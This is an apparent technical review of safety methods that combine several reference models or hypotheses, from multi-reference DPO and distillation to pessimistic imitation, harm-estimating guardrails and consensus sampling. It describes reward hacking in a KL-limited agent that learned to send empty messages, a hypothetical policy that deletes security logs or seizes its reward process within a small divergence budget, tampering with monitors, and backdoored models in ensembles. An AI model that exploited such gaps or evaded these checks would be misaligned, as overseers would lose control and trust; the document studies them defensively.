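Before the exact solution was known, Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, used an approximation to the reverse penalty that leads to a harmonic mean. Since the harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric mean, substituting it for G makes the penalty larger and gives a lower bound on the objective, which is easy to maximize. The solution is the usual one, with the harmonic mean as the reference:

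h(y) = 1 / ( w₁ / q₁(y) + … + wₙ / qₙ(y) )

The rescaled harmonic mean keeps the hard veto and strengthens the soft one. Before any reward is applied, the unsafe output has a probability of 4.8% under the rescaled harmonic mean of the softened C and D, compared with 18% under the geometric mean and 49% under the arithmetic mean.

Le and colleagues use this reference in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · ln( p(y) / q(y) ) as an implicit reward and trains the model so that the preferred answer gets a higher reward than the rejected one. The calculation uses the reference models' probabilities only for answers in these pairs, so a very low reference probability for any other output has no direct effect on training.

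Another part of the method removes most of the veto. The references may come from different developers and give very different probabilities to the same text, which can make training unstable. Le and colleagues therefore clip the other references' log-probabilities to within a fraction ε of those from the model that training starts from. For example, if the starting model gives an output a probability of 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the method keeps every other reference's probability between 0.079 and 0.126, so even a probability of one in a billion becomes 0.079. The range is wider for long answers, which have much smaller probabilities, but a second reference can never rule out an answer that the starting model supports. Clipping also limits the effect of a bad second reference, so the result depends mainly on the starting model.

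The experiments combined two or three references and trained models with about 1 billion or 7 billion parameters. The method ranked held-out answers correctly more often than single-reference DPO on three small preference data sets, each tried with two pairs of models. Its lead in the six comparisons ranged from 0.3 to 6.5 percentage points. It also beat DPO by an average of 1.2% on a set of general language benchmarks. These tests did not measure how often a trained model writes something harmful.

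### Averaging weights instead of outputs

In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) make a single reference by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models, a technique known as a model soup. They trained both models on the same data with different random seeds, and mixing them equally worked best. A soup takes less compute to run than two references, but its probabilities are neither the geometric nor the arithmetic mean of the two models' probabilities.

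Averaging two models' weights can give a very different result from either way of averaging their probabilities. In a toy network, the score of an unsafe output is the product of two weights, and the score of a safe output is always 0. One model has weights of 5 and −2, and the other has −2 and 5. Each gives the unsafe output a score of −10, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 0.00005. Averaging the weights gives 1.5 and 1.5, for a score of 2.25 and a probability of 0.90, so the averaged model usually returns an output that the original models almost never return. Averaging the probabilities either way would have given 0.00005.

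Real soups usually behave better because the models have similar weights. Over a short distance, a network's scores change almost linearly with its weights, so the soup's scores are close to the average of the two models' scores. Averaging scores before the softmax gives the geometric mean, so a soup of similar models should apply something like a soft veto. There is less reason to expect this when training has moved the weights of a safe and an unsafe model far apart. Aminian and colleagues point out more generally that the method has no theoretical guarantees.

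### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 measured

Most recent tests of training with several references or teachers measured ability, and none of those below included a deliberately unsafe one. The most direct evidence on safety comes from He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, who penalize the policy for departing from both the initial model and the current one, a copy from the latest round of training. They prove that the two penalties equal one toward a weighted geometric mean. (They call the penalties "forward", although the policy comes first in both, so the order of the arguments is a better guide than the name.)

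GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from the trained and initial models for harmlessness. The trained model won 85.84% of the comparisons, while a model trained with GRPO, a widely used method, won 85.50%, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap in helpfulness was much larger, at 93.16% to 86.93%. With a different base model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, the harmlessness figures were 81.28% and 79.63%. The method therefore seems to improve helpfulness without making the model less harmless, but win rates don't measure how often either model still produces harmful answers.

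Nor do these results test a veto by an independent model, since the current model descends from the initial one. If α is the initial model's weight and the rewards stay fixed, repeated rounds of exact training converge on

p(y) = q₀(y) · exp( r(y) / (α · β) ) / Z

where q₀ is the initial model. The current model has dropped out of the formula, and the reward counts 1/α times as much as it does after one round. At α = 0.1, a value that He and colleagues used in some of their experiments, it counts ten times as much. A zero in the initial model would still hold, but a soft veto would become far easier to override. When they set α to zero, removing the initial model's influence, the policy exploited the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its answers lacked the marker that ends a response.

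Adding more references may not even improve ordinary preference training. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a model with seven references and several ways of weighting them. On SafeRLHF, a data set of safety preferences, DPO with a single reference beat every multi-reference method for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, a general data set, only one multi-reference method did better than single-reference DPO. Some of the others, including the method of Le and colleagues, became numerically unstable on UltraFeedback's longer answers. The study was small, with 5,000 training pairs and a model of half a billion parameters. It measured only whether the model ranked the preferred answer higher and did not evaluate the answers the model wrote, even for safety.

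Wu and Echarghaoui found that two of the weighting schemes gave most of the weight to a faulty reference, Phi-3-Medium. These schemes favored references that distinguished most sharply between preferred and rejected answers, and Phi-3-Medium was both the most confident and the most often wrong. They concluded that a reference mainly checks that the text stays coherent, and that one is probably enough. They also note that the experiments by Aminian and colleagues never used more than two references.

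The same mathematics appears in distillation, where a student model learns to match the output probabilities of one or more teachers. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) averaged the reverse penalties toward three teachers, specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions. Equal penalty weights, which pull the student toward the teachers' geometric mean at each token, raised its overall score from 24.89 to 27.95. Averaging the teachers' internal weights produced a model that scored 26.66. Sending each prompt to the right specialist gave 30.18, and the paper's own method, which adjusts the penalty weights at every token, gave 30.04 without needing to know the type of prompt. The paper did not test safety.

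Their weighting method could weaken a safety veto. It gives the most weight to the teacher that has moved furthest from the teachers' shared starting model, relative to how far that teacher usually moves, regardless of direction. A teacher that has learned to favor an unsafe token can gain as much weight as one that has learned to avoid it. A teacher that rejects an unsafe token exactly as strongly as the starting model did gets a weight of zero, which removes even a hard veto.

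Large-scale training uses similar objectives. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model, gives a weighted sum of reverse penalties toward more than ten specialist teachers. Taken literally, this would let any teacher with a positive weight penalize any output. But DeepSeek intends the student to learn from the specialist relevant to each task, and its system sorts training samples by teacher, which suggests that each sample has only one teacher. The report's standard benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents and agent tasks.

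*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) describes the usual form of multi-teacher distillation as sending each prompt to a single teacher, which involves no pooling. A teacher trained to refuse dangerous requests then does not affect training on prompts sent to the coding teacher, so safety depends on the routing and on each specialist separately.

*Micius-Flash* (2026) combines this routing with a forward penalty. To save computation, its training compares the student with the teacher on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and lumps all the others into one category. If the teacher spreads a probability of 0.001 over thousands of these other tokens, a student that puts the whole 0.001 on a single unsafe one has the same loss as a student that spreads it as the teacher does.

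## Averaging over hypotheses or trusting the most cautious one

A reference model often imitates people whom the developers trust. It learns from a limited record of what they did, and several hypotheses about what they would do next may fit that record equally well. The model can average the probabilities that these hypotheses assign to each action, or it can use the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns. The two methods may agree about everything in the record and still differ completely in a new situation.

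### One surviving hypothesis can license an act

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study an imitator that averages over hypotheses about a trusted person. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, and the imitator's prediction is their linear pool. Whenever the person acts, the imitator updates each hypothesis's weight in proportion to the probability it gave to that action, as in Raiffa's theorem, to get the posterior weights.

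Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a system administrator. Under the first, the administrator never deletes the security logs. Under the second, the administrator behaves identically until a new type of alert appears, then deletes the logs every day. The second hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.001. Until the alert appears, no amount of data can lower that weight, because both hypotheses predict every action equally well.

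When the alert appears, the average gives deletion a probability of 0.001. A system that then deletes the logs with certainty has a KL divergence from the average of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), but if the first hypothesis is true, its divergence from the real administrator is infinite. The total divergence from the average is still 6.9 nats after a thousand daily deletions, because the average gives the whole sequence of deletions a probability of 0.001.

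Part of the problem is that training an imitator to predict a person's actions keeps only the forward divergence, KL(person ‖ imitator), small. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, while the imitator and a new system both take it 1% of the time. KL(system ‖ imitator) is then zero and KL(person ‖ imitator) is about 0.01, but KL(system ‖ person) is infinite.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a general version of the example using Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions, and a program's prior weight halves with every extra bit of length. Let E be any event that has never happened before. The theorem states that once E occurs, some policy can earn as close to the maximum expected reward as we like while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below Δ · ln 2 nats, where

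Δ = K(reward) + K(E) + K(target) + d

The first two terms are the lengths, in bits, of the shortest programs that compute the reward and recognize E. The third is the length of the shortest program for a number that encodes how much reward the policy should earn, and d is a small constant.

The proof builds rival hypotheses like the second one about the administrator. It takes any program that imitates the person and adds an instruction to search, once E has happened, for a policy that earns more than the target reward and then follow it. The addition takes at most Δ bits, so the altered program has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of the original. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so the data can't change the ratio between their weights. The altered programs together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. This means the average gives any sequence of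 actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ · ln 2. If the added instruction took 100 bits, for example, the policy could pursue reward for the rest of its lifetime with a total divergence of at most about 69 nats.

This limit doesn't depend on how safely the person behaved or how long the imitator watched. More data helps only because simple events stop being new once they have happened, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular time step is a new event, and even a distant step such as 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to describe. A system can also imitate the person perfectly until a suitable event occurs, which leaves its whole KL budget for what comes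 after.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy is available at a small penalty, but it doesn't show that the policy is harmful. For that, the paper relies on earlier arguments that near-maximal reward often requires bad behavior, such as taking control of the process that assigns the reward. Another limitation is that no real computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues respond that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to it.

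They also considered limiting the total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction, instead of the KL divergence, and found it worse. Under that limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely than under the reference, even when the reference is the trusted person and not an imitation. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference.

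### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral's base model, the version without further training on instructions, played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. The same base model was also the agent's reference.

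A low fixed penalty per token stopped restraining the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. The researchers instead built a limit into the agent that kept its total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation within 10 or 20 nats.

The agents moved toward sending empty messages, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and an empty message from the teacher tends to produce one. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages and to switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies and therefore more reward into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move toward empty messages.

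As in the administrator example, most of the divergence came at the start. After a few empty messages, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing added very little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The divergence per token had fallen, yet the agent behaved no more like the base model. Developers who track only the average per token could miss this kind of change.

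GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The margins of error were about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

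A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰) into the agent's normal behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from real people's behavior than from the model that imitates them. They could not measure this directly.

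The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives too much probability to simple behavior and that an agent can exploit this. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The resulting teacher was also unhelpful rather than dangerous. The experiment was small, with three agents at each budget after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little.

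### Taking the lowest plausible probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a remedy. Its imitator ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. Instead of rescaling these probabilities to sum to one, it uses the leftover as the probability of asking the person what to do.

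Here is an example with four hypotheses about how the administrator would respond to a request.

| | Weight | Comply | Decline | Delete the logs | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Hypothesis 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Average | | 0.645 | 0.327 | 0.028 | 0 |
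| Minimum, α = 0.1 | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Minimum, α = 0.05 | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Minimum, α = 0.005 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With α at 0.05, hypothesis 4 drops out because its weight of 0.01 is less than 0.05 times the total weight of 1. A system that always deletes the logs then has an infinite divergence from the minimum, compared with 3.6 nats from the average. Lowering α to 0.005 brings hypothesis 4 back, and its zeros veto everything else, so the imitator always asks for help. Raising α to 0.1 removes hypothesis 3 as well, which reduces the requests for help. But if hypothesis 3 is true, the imitator complies 60% of the time, while the administrator would comply 50% of the time.

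Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use this minimum as the reference model in training. Let m be the minimum, μ the person's true distribution and π the policy in training. If μ is among the hypotheses that the imitator keeps, then

m(y) ≤ μ(y) for every action y, so

KL(π ‖ m) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / m(y) ) ≥ Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / μ(y) ) = KL(π ‖ μ)

Any policy whose KL divergence from the minimum is within a given limit is therefore within the same limit of the real person's policy. If the person would never take an action, no policy with a finite KL penalty can take it either. The paper sums up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

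The policy must be able to decline to act. When the hypotheses disagree about everything, as they do when α is 0.005, the minimum is zero for every action, and any policy that acts has an infinite penalty. Rescaling the minimum to sum to one would let the policy choose an action again, but it would break the inequality m(y) ≤ μ(y), which the whole proof depends on.

The proof also requires the true hypothesis μ to stay on the list. If its prior weight is w, it stays there forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, because the inverse of its posterior weight doesn't rise on average. Each action y by the person multiplies this inverse by ξ(y)/μ(y), where ξ is the average over all hypotheses. The expected value of that factor is at most Σ μ(y) · ξ(y)/μ(y) = Σ ξ(y) = 1.

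The weight of the true hypothesis has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain this by comparison with a stock that never makes money on average. If the stock's price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, investors could profit by buying it and waiting for that to happen. With a prior weight of one in a million for the true hypothesis, a 99% guarantee requires an α of about 10⁻⁸. Such a low α keeps hypotheses with very little support, and each of them can veto an action.

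### How often the imitator asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rare. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ A · (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions and w is again the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The sum runs over all time, so θₜ has to shrink toward zero. But because the bound applies to cubes, the requests need never stop completely. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would sum to only about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and continue to ask forever.

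They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Clients quit if their recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about the agent's choices. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Most steps needed no recommendation. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible hypotheses gave one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used 11%.

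The bound is far too loose for anyone to have predicted this from it. With equal prior weights and the simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum of the cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better bound exists.

Asking for help also weakens the guarantee over long periods. Suppose hypothesis 1 in the table is true and α is 0.05. The imitator declines by itself 30% of the time. It asks the administrator another 20% of the time, and the administrator declines in 30% of those cases, which adds 6%. The total is 36%, compared with 30% for the administrator alone. In general, an action can become more likely by a factor of up to 1 + θₜ at each step. An excess of 1% per step would compound to a factor of about 145 over 500 steps.

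Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event the person would make very unlikely stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, but their upper limit on its probability shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of its probability when the person acts. The guarantee is exact only for actions that the person has zero probability of taking. The imitator will never take those actions either, as long as the true hypothesis is on the list.

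These results assume that one of the hypotheses describes the person exactly, which is unrealistic for any computer model of a person. There is also no tractable way to find the lowest probability among all plausible hypotheses, so Cohen, Bengio and colleagues couldn't test their remedy on Mixtral. They suggest that an ensemble of trained models might stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. If the true hypothesis is the only cautious one and the ensemble lacks it, the ensemble provides no veto.

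*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach to rewards by using the lowest of several estimates.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter discussing *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposed checking that an agent's text looks normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. Persistent silence might pass the first check and fail the second, but the commenter noted that someone would need to test this.

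Instead of using hypotheses about the person, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) assume that if a mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is probably also safe in similar ones. An algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* divides the possible situations into small ranges and asks the mentor when it first encounters a situation in a new range, so the number of ranges limits the number of requests. It aims to maximize the probability of never having a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one at each step. This standard is demanding because a 99.9% chance of safety at each of 1,000 steps gives only a 37% chance overall. Under their assumptions, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's over time. The method is much simpler to compute than a minimum over all plausible hypotheses, but it needs a measure of similarity that groups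 situations by which actions are safe in them.

### The highest plausible risk of harm

The same choice arises when a guardrail, a check that can block an AI system's actions, has to estimate the risk of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority can outvote that member, whereas the highest estimate can't be lower than the true risk. Taking the highest estimate is the veto rule here because the members estimate harm, not permission.

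Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and put the risk of an action at 0.1%, 2% and 60%. The weighted average is 1.45%, so a guardrail that averages and has a 5% limit allows the action. A veto based on the highest estimate, 60%, blocks it. Averaging has allowed a very dangerous action if the third theory is true, and the veto has blocked a nearly harmless one if the first is true.

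Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove two main bounds. The first applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its estimate of harm, finds the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's estimate. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight of all. Write w* and h* for its weight and estimate, and w and h for those of the theory that the guardrail picks. Then

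w* · h ≥ w · h ≥ w* · h*

and dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*, so the guardrail doesn't underestimate the risk.

This method can underestimate the risk until the true theory has the largest weight. If the true theory has a weight of 0.01 and puts the risk at 60%, its product is 0.006. A rival with a weight of 0.99 and an estimate of 1% has a product of 0.0099, so the guardrail uses the rival's 1%. The theorem guarantees that these failures eventually stop but doesn't give the number of observations required.

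The second bound allows the data to change over time, as they do when an agent's own actions affect what it sees. It uses the same list of plausible hypotheses as the pessimistic imitator. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always stays on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is never below the true risk.

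Keeping several theories also helps guard against tampering. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the monitoring system *records* harm. While the monitoring works, the two make identical predictions, so data can't favor the right one. Averaging splits the weight between them according to their priors. With a small enough α, the list is very likely to keep both, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable the monitor if the first theory counts that as harmful.

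### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these guardrails on a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. There were ten arms, each with a random set of up to ten features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that counted. The agent didn't know which features counted, so there were 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the arms with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous.

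Each episode ended after 25 choices, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared the two guardrails based on their bounds with one that averaged over theories and one that was given the true theory.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions with a strict risk limit, many with a limit of 10% |
| Averages over theories | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent ones with a looser limit |
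| Highest estimate, α near 1 | Rarely rejected an arm, so explosions were frequent |
| Highest estimate, middling α | Much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Highest estimate, α near 0 | Rejected almost everything, with few explosions and little reward |
| Highest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as the highest estimate with a low α |

Even perfect knowledge didn't help much with a 10% limit, because the limit applied to each choice separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion.

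The test doesn't show that the most cautious theory is a better guide than the average, but its conditions were close to ideal for averaging. The researchers drew the true theory at random from the same 1,024 that the agent started with, and the agent correctly gave each an equal prior weight, so the average was calibrated. The case for a veto is strongest when the prior is badly wrong, for example when it gives a real danger very little weight, and this experiment didn't include such a case.

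The formal guarantee covers only small values of α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the probability that the guardrail avoids underestimating the risk is at least 1 − 1,024 · α. This bound is about 90% when α is 0.0001, but it is negative, and so guarantees nothing, when α is above 0.001. In practice, when α was large, the highest estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the bound guaranteed, but mostly for arms with a low risk. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

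Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. Some simple theory that fits all the data may treat harmless actions as harmful, and more data of the same kind won't rule it out. Computing the list of plausible theories is also much harder than approximating the average. A neural network that estimates the risk would make errors, which an agent might learn to exploit. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that the estimates can at least improve as computing power grows, without requiring unlimited data.

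### Later guardrails return to a single estimate

Later work on guardrails has relied more on averaging. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would block another system's action if the estimated probability of harm crossed a threshold. The proposal keeps some features of a veto. The guardrail can identify the safest option when some interpretations of a policy suggest harm, and it can refuse questions whose premises are so improbable that its estimates become unreliable.

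Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a more formal guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Many of them work at LawZero, an AI safety organization that Bengio founded. The guardrail uses a single estimate of harm, averaged over all theories. If releasing an answer would raise the log odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with withholding it, the system returns no prediction.

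Measuring the increase in log odds makes an averaging guardrail more sensitive to a minority theory. In the earlier example, the three theories gave an average risk of 1.45%. If withholding the answer carries a risk of 0.1%, the log odds rise by about 2.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the answer, even though 1.45% may sound low. But the theory that predicts a 60% risk still needs enough weight to move the average. If its weight were 0.0001 and the other theories put the risk at 0.1%, the average would be about 0.106%, the log odds would rise by only 0.06, and the guardrail would release the answer. A guardrail that used the highest estimate would withhold it as long as the theory stayed on the list.

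The 2024 bounds compare the guardrail's estimate with the true risk. The theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead limits the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm compared with the ideal Bayesian average. That probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

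The paper argues that both numbers in its bound should be small, because a dangerous predictor would need to make many coordinated errors and the training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. In its example, a chatbot guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. That figure relies on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. If a single misunderstanding of what counts as harm caused all 10,000 errors, the probability could be close to 1%. The paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

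Even a predictor that matched the ideal average perfectly could miss a danger that the average underweights. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. They also point out that many answers, each below the threshold, could add up to a serious risk, so a series of answers needs a separate safety check. Approximating the average efficiently, with reliable uncertainty estimates, remains future work.

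LawZero says that its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim concerns the predictor. A guardrail built on the predictor still needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold prevents more harm but also withholds more harmless answers.

Averaging can also produce something close to a veto if the possible losses are large enough. In *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents*, a Bayesian agent considers hypotheses under which a novel scheme leads to a very large loss. Suppose a familiar strategy earns 0.9, and a new scheme earns 1 under every hypothesis except one, which has a weight of 0.001 and predicts a loss of 1,000. The scheme's expected value is then 0.999 − 1, or −0.001, so the agent prefers the familiar strategy. If the predicted loss were only 10, the expected value would be 0.989 and the agent would choose the scheme.

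The agent also hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it expects falls below a fixed threshold. The paper proves that an event with a sufficiently simple description never happens under the agent's own reward-seeking policy unless a mentor has already brought it about. The theorem of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues relies on such simple events happening without precedent.

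## Sampling only where models agree

The cautious imitator in the previous section lets any plausible hypothesis veto an action, so one bad hypothesis can make it ask for help every time. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a rule for combining whole models that avoids this weakness. A minority of hostile models can't make the combined system release unsafe outputs much more often than the honest models would. If the honest models are a majority and their distributions overlap enough, the minority can't stop the system from answering either. The people who run it don't need to know which models are hostile or define what counts as harmful.

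### How consensus sampling works

Suppose there are k models, and the developer believes that at least s of them are safe. The developer also sets R, the largest number of attempts allowed for each request. A program then follows these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these from lowest to highest.
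3. Release y with probability L(y) / m(y), where L(y) is the mean of the s lowest probabilities and m(y) is the mean of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

The ratio can't exceed one, because the mean of the s lowest probabilities is never above the mean of them all. It is close to one when the models roughly agree about y, and small when a few models give y a much higher probability than the rest do. If three models give y probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.9 and s is 2, the program accepts only about one in 300 draws of y.

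The first step draws y with probability m(y), so the chance that a single attempt both draws and releases y is m(y) · L(y) / m(y), which equals L(y). Summing L(y) over all outputs gives Z, the chance that one attempt releases anything. The program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Each attempt requires one draw and k probability lookups, so the method works only with models that provide the probability of a complete output.

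### Why the risk stays bounded

For any set U of unsafe outputs, a model's risk is the total probability it gives to U. One attempt releases an output in U with probability Σ_{y∈U} L(y). The probability that at least one of R attempts does so is at most R times this sum.

Now take the s models with the lowest risk. For any single output, L(y) is the mean of the s lowest probabilities, so it can't exceed the mean over these particular s models. Summing over U gives

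Σ L(y) ≤ average risk of the s safest models, so

probability of an unsafe release ≤ R · average risk of the s safest models

The argument holds for every possible set U at once, so nobody has to specify what is unsafe. It also holds whatever the other k − s models do.

The factor R is often an overestimate. The exact factor is (1 − (1 − Z)^R) / Z, which never exceeds 1/Z however many attempts the program makes. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can abstain as rarely and have a smaller factor in the worst case. For example, a rule that never abstains and differs from L(y) / Z must give some output a probability above L(y) / Z. If the s models that give this output the lowest probabilities are the safe ones, the rule's factor is above 1/Z.

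The guarantee is relative to the safest models, so it is weak if even those models are unsafe. If their average risk on some prompt is 10%, the method's risk could reach 40% with four attempts. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which make a model misbehave on certain trigger prompts, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. This is because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, while one jailbreak often works on many models.

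### Moving from veto to averaging

Consensus sampling can act as a veto rule, an averaging rule or something in between, depending on s. In the following example, two honest models never produce the unsafe output and a hostile one always does. The last three rows give the probabilities for a single attempt.

| | Safe output 1 | Safe output 2 | Unsafe output | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First honest model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
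| Second honest model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Hostile model | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| s = 3 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0 |
| s = 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| s = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With s = 3, the program accepts every draw, so it samples from the linear pool and a third of its outputs are unsafe. With s = 1, L(y) is the lowest probability that any model gives to y. The hostile model vetoes both safe outputs by giving them zero probability, and the honest models veto the unsafe one in the same way, so the program always abstains. With s = 2, the program ignores the highest of the three probabilities for each output. The hostile model's support for the unsafe output no longer counts, and its zeros only halve the chances of the safe outputs. A single attempt fails 55% of the time, so four attempts all fail about 9% of the time (0.55⁴).

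In general, the program can release an output only if at least k − s + 1 of the k models give it nonzero probability, and ruling an output out takes s models giving it zero probability. With five models and s = 3, both thresholds are three, so two hostile models can't get an output released on their own or rule one out entirely.

This also protects against the rescaling failure described earlier, in which one hostile model made every rescaled veto rule release an unsafe output. In that example, with s = 2, four attempts release the unsafe output 0.2% of the time, and unlimited attempts would release it 0.22%. With s = 1, four attempts release it 0.4% of the time, but unlimited attempts would have the same effect as rescaling. The limit on attempts therefore matters most when s is low.

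Setting s too high is dangerous. Suppose the developer sets s = 2 but two of the three models in the table are hostile. The two lowest probabilities for the unsafe output are 0 and 1, so each attempt has a 50% chance of releasing it, and the chance over four attempts is 94%. The theorem still holds, but the average risk of the two safest models is 50% because one of them is hostile.

### How much overlap the method needs

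Unlike the bound on risk, the bound on abstention depends on how much the safe models agree. It also requires s to be more than half of k, since s hostile models could otherwise veto everything. Let O be the overlap of k − s + 1 of the safe models, chosen to make it as large as possible. Kalai and colleagues prove that

probability of abstention ≤ (1 − O / s)^R

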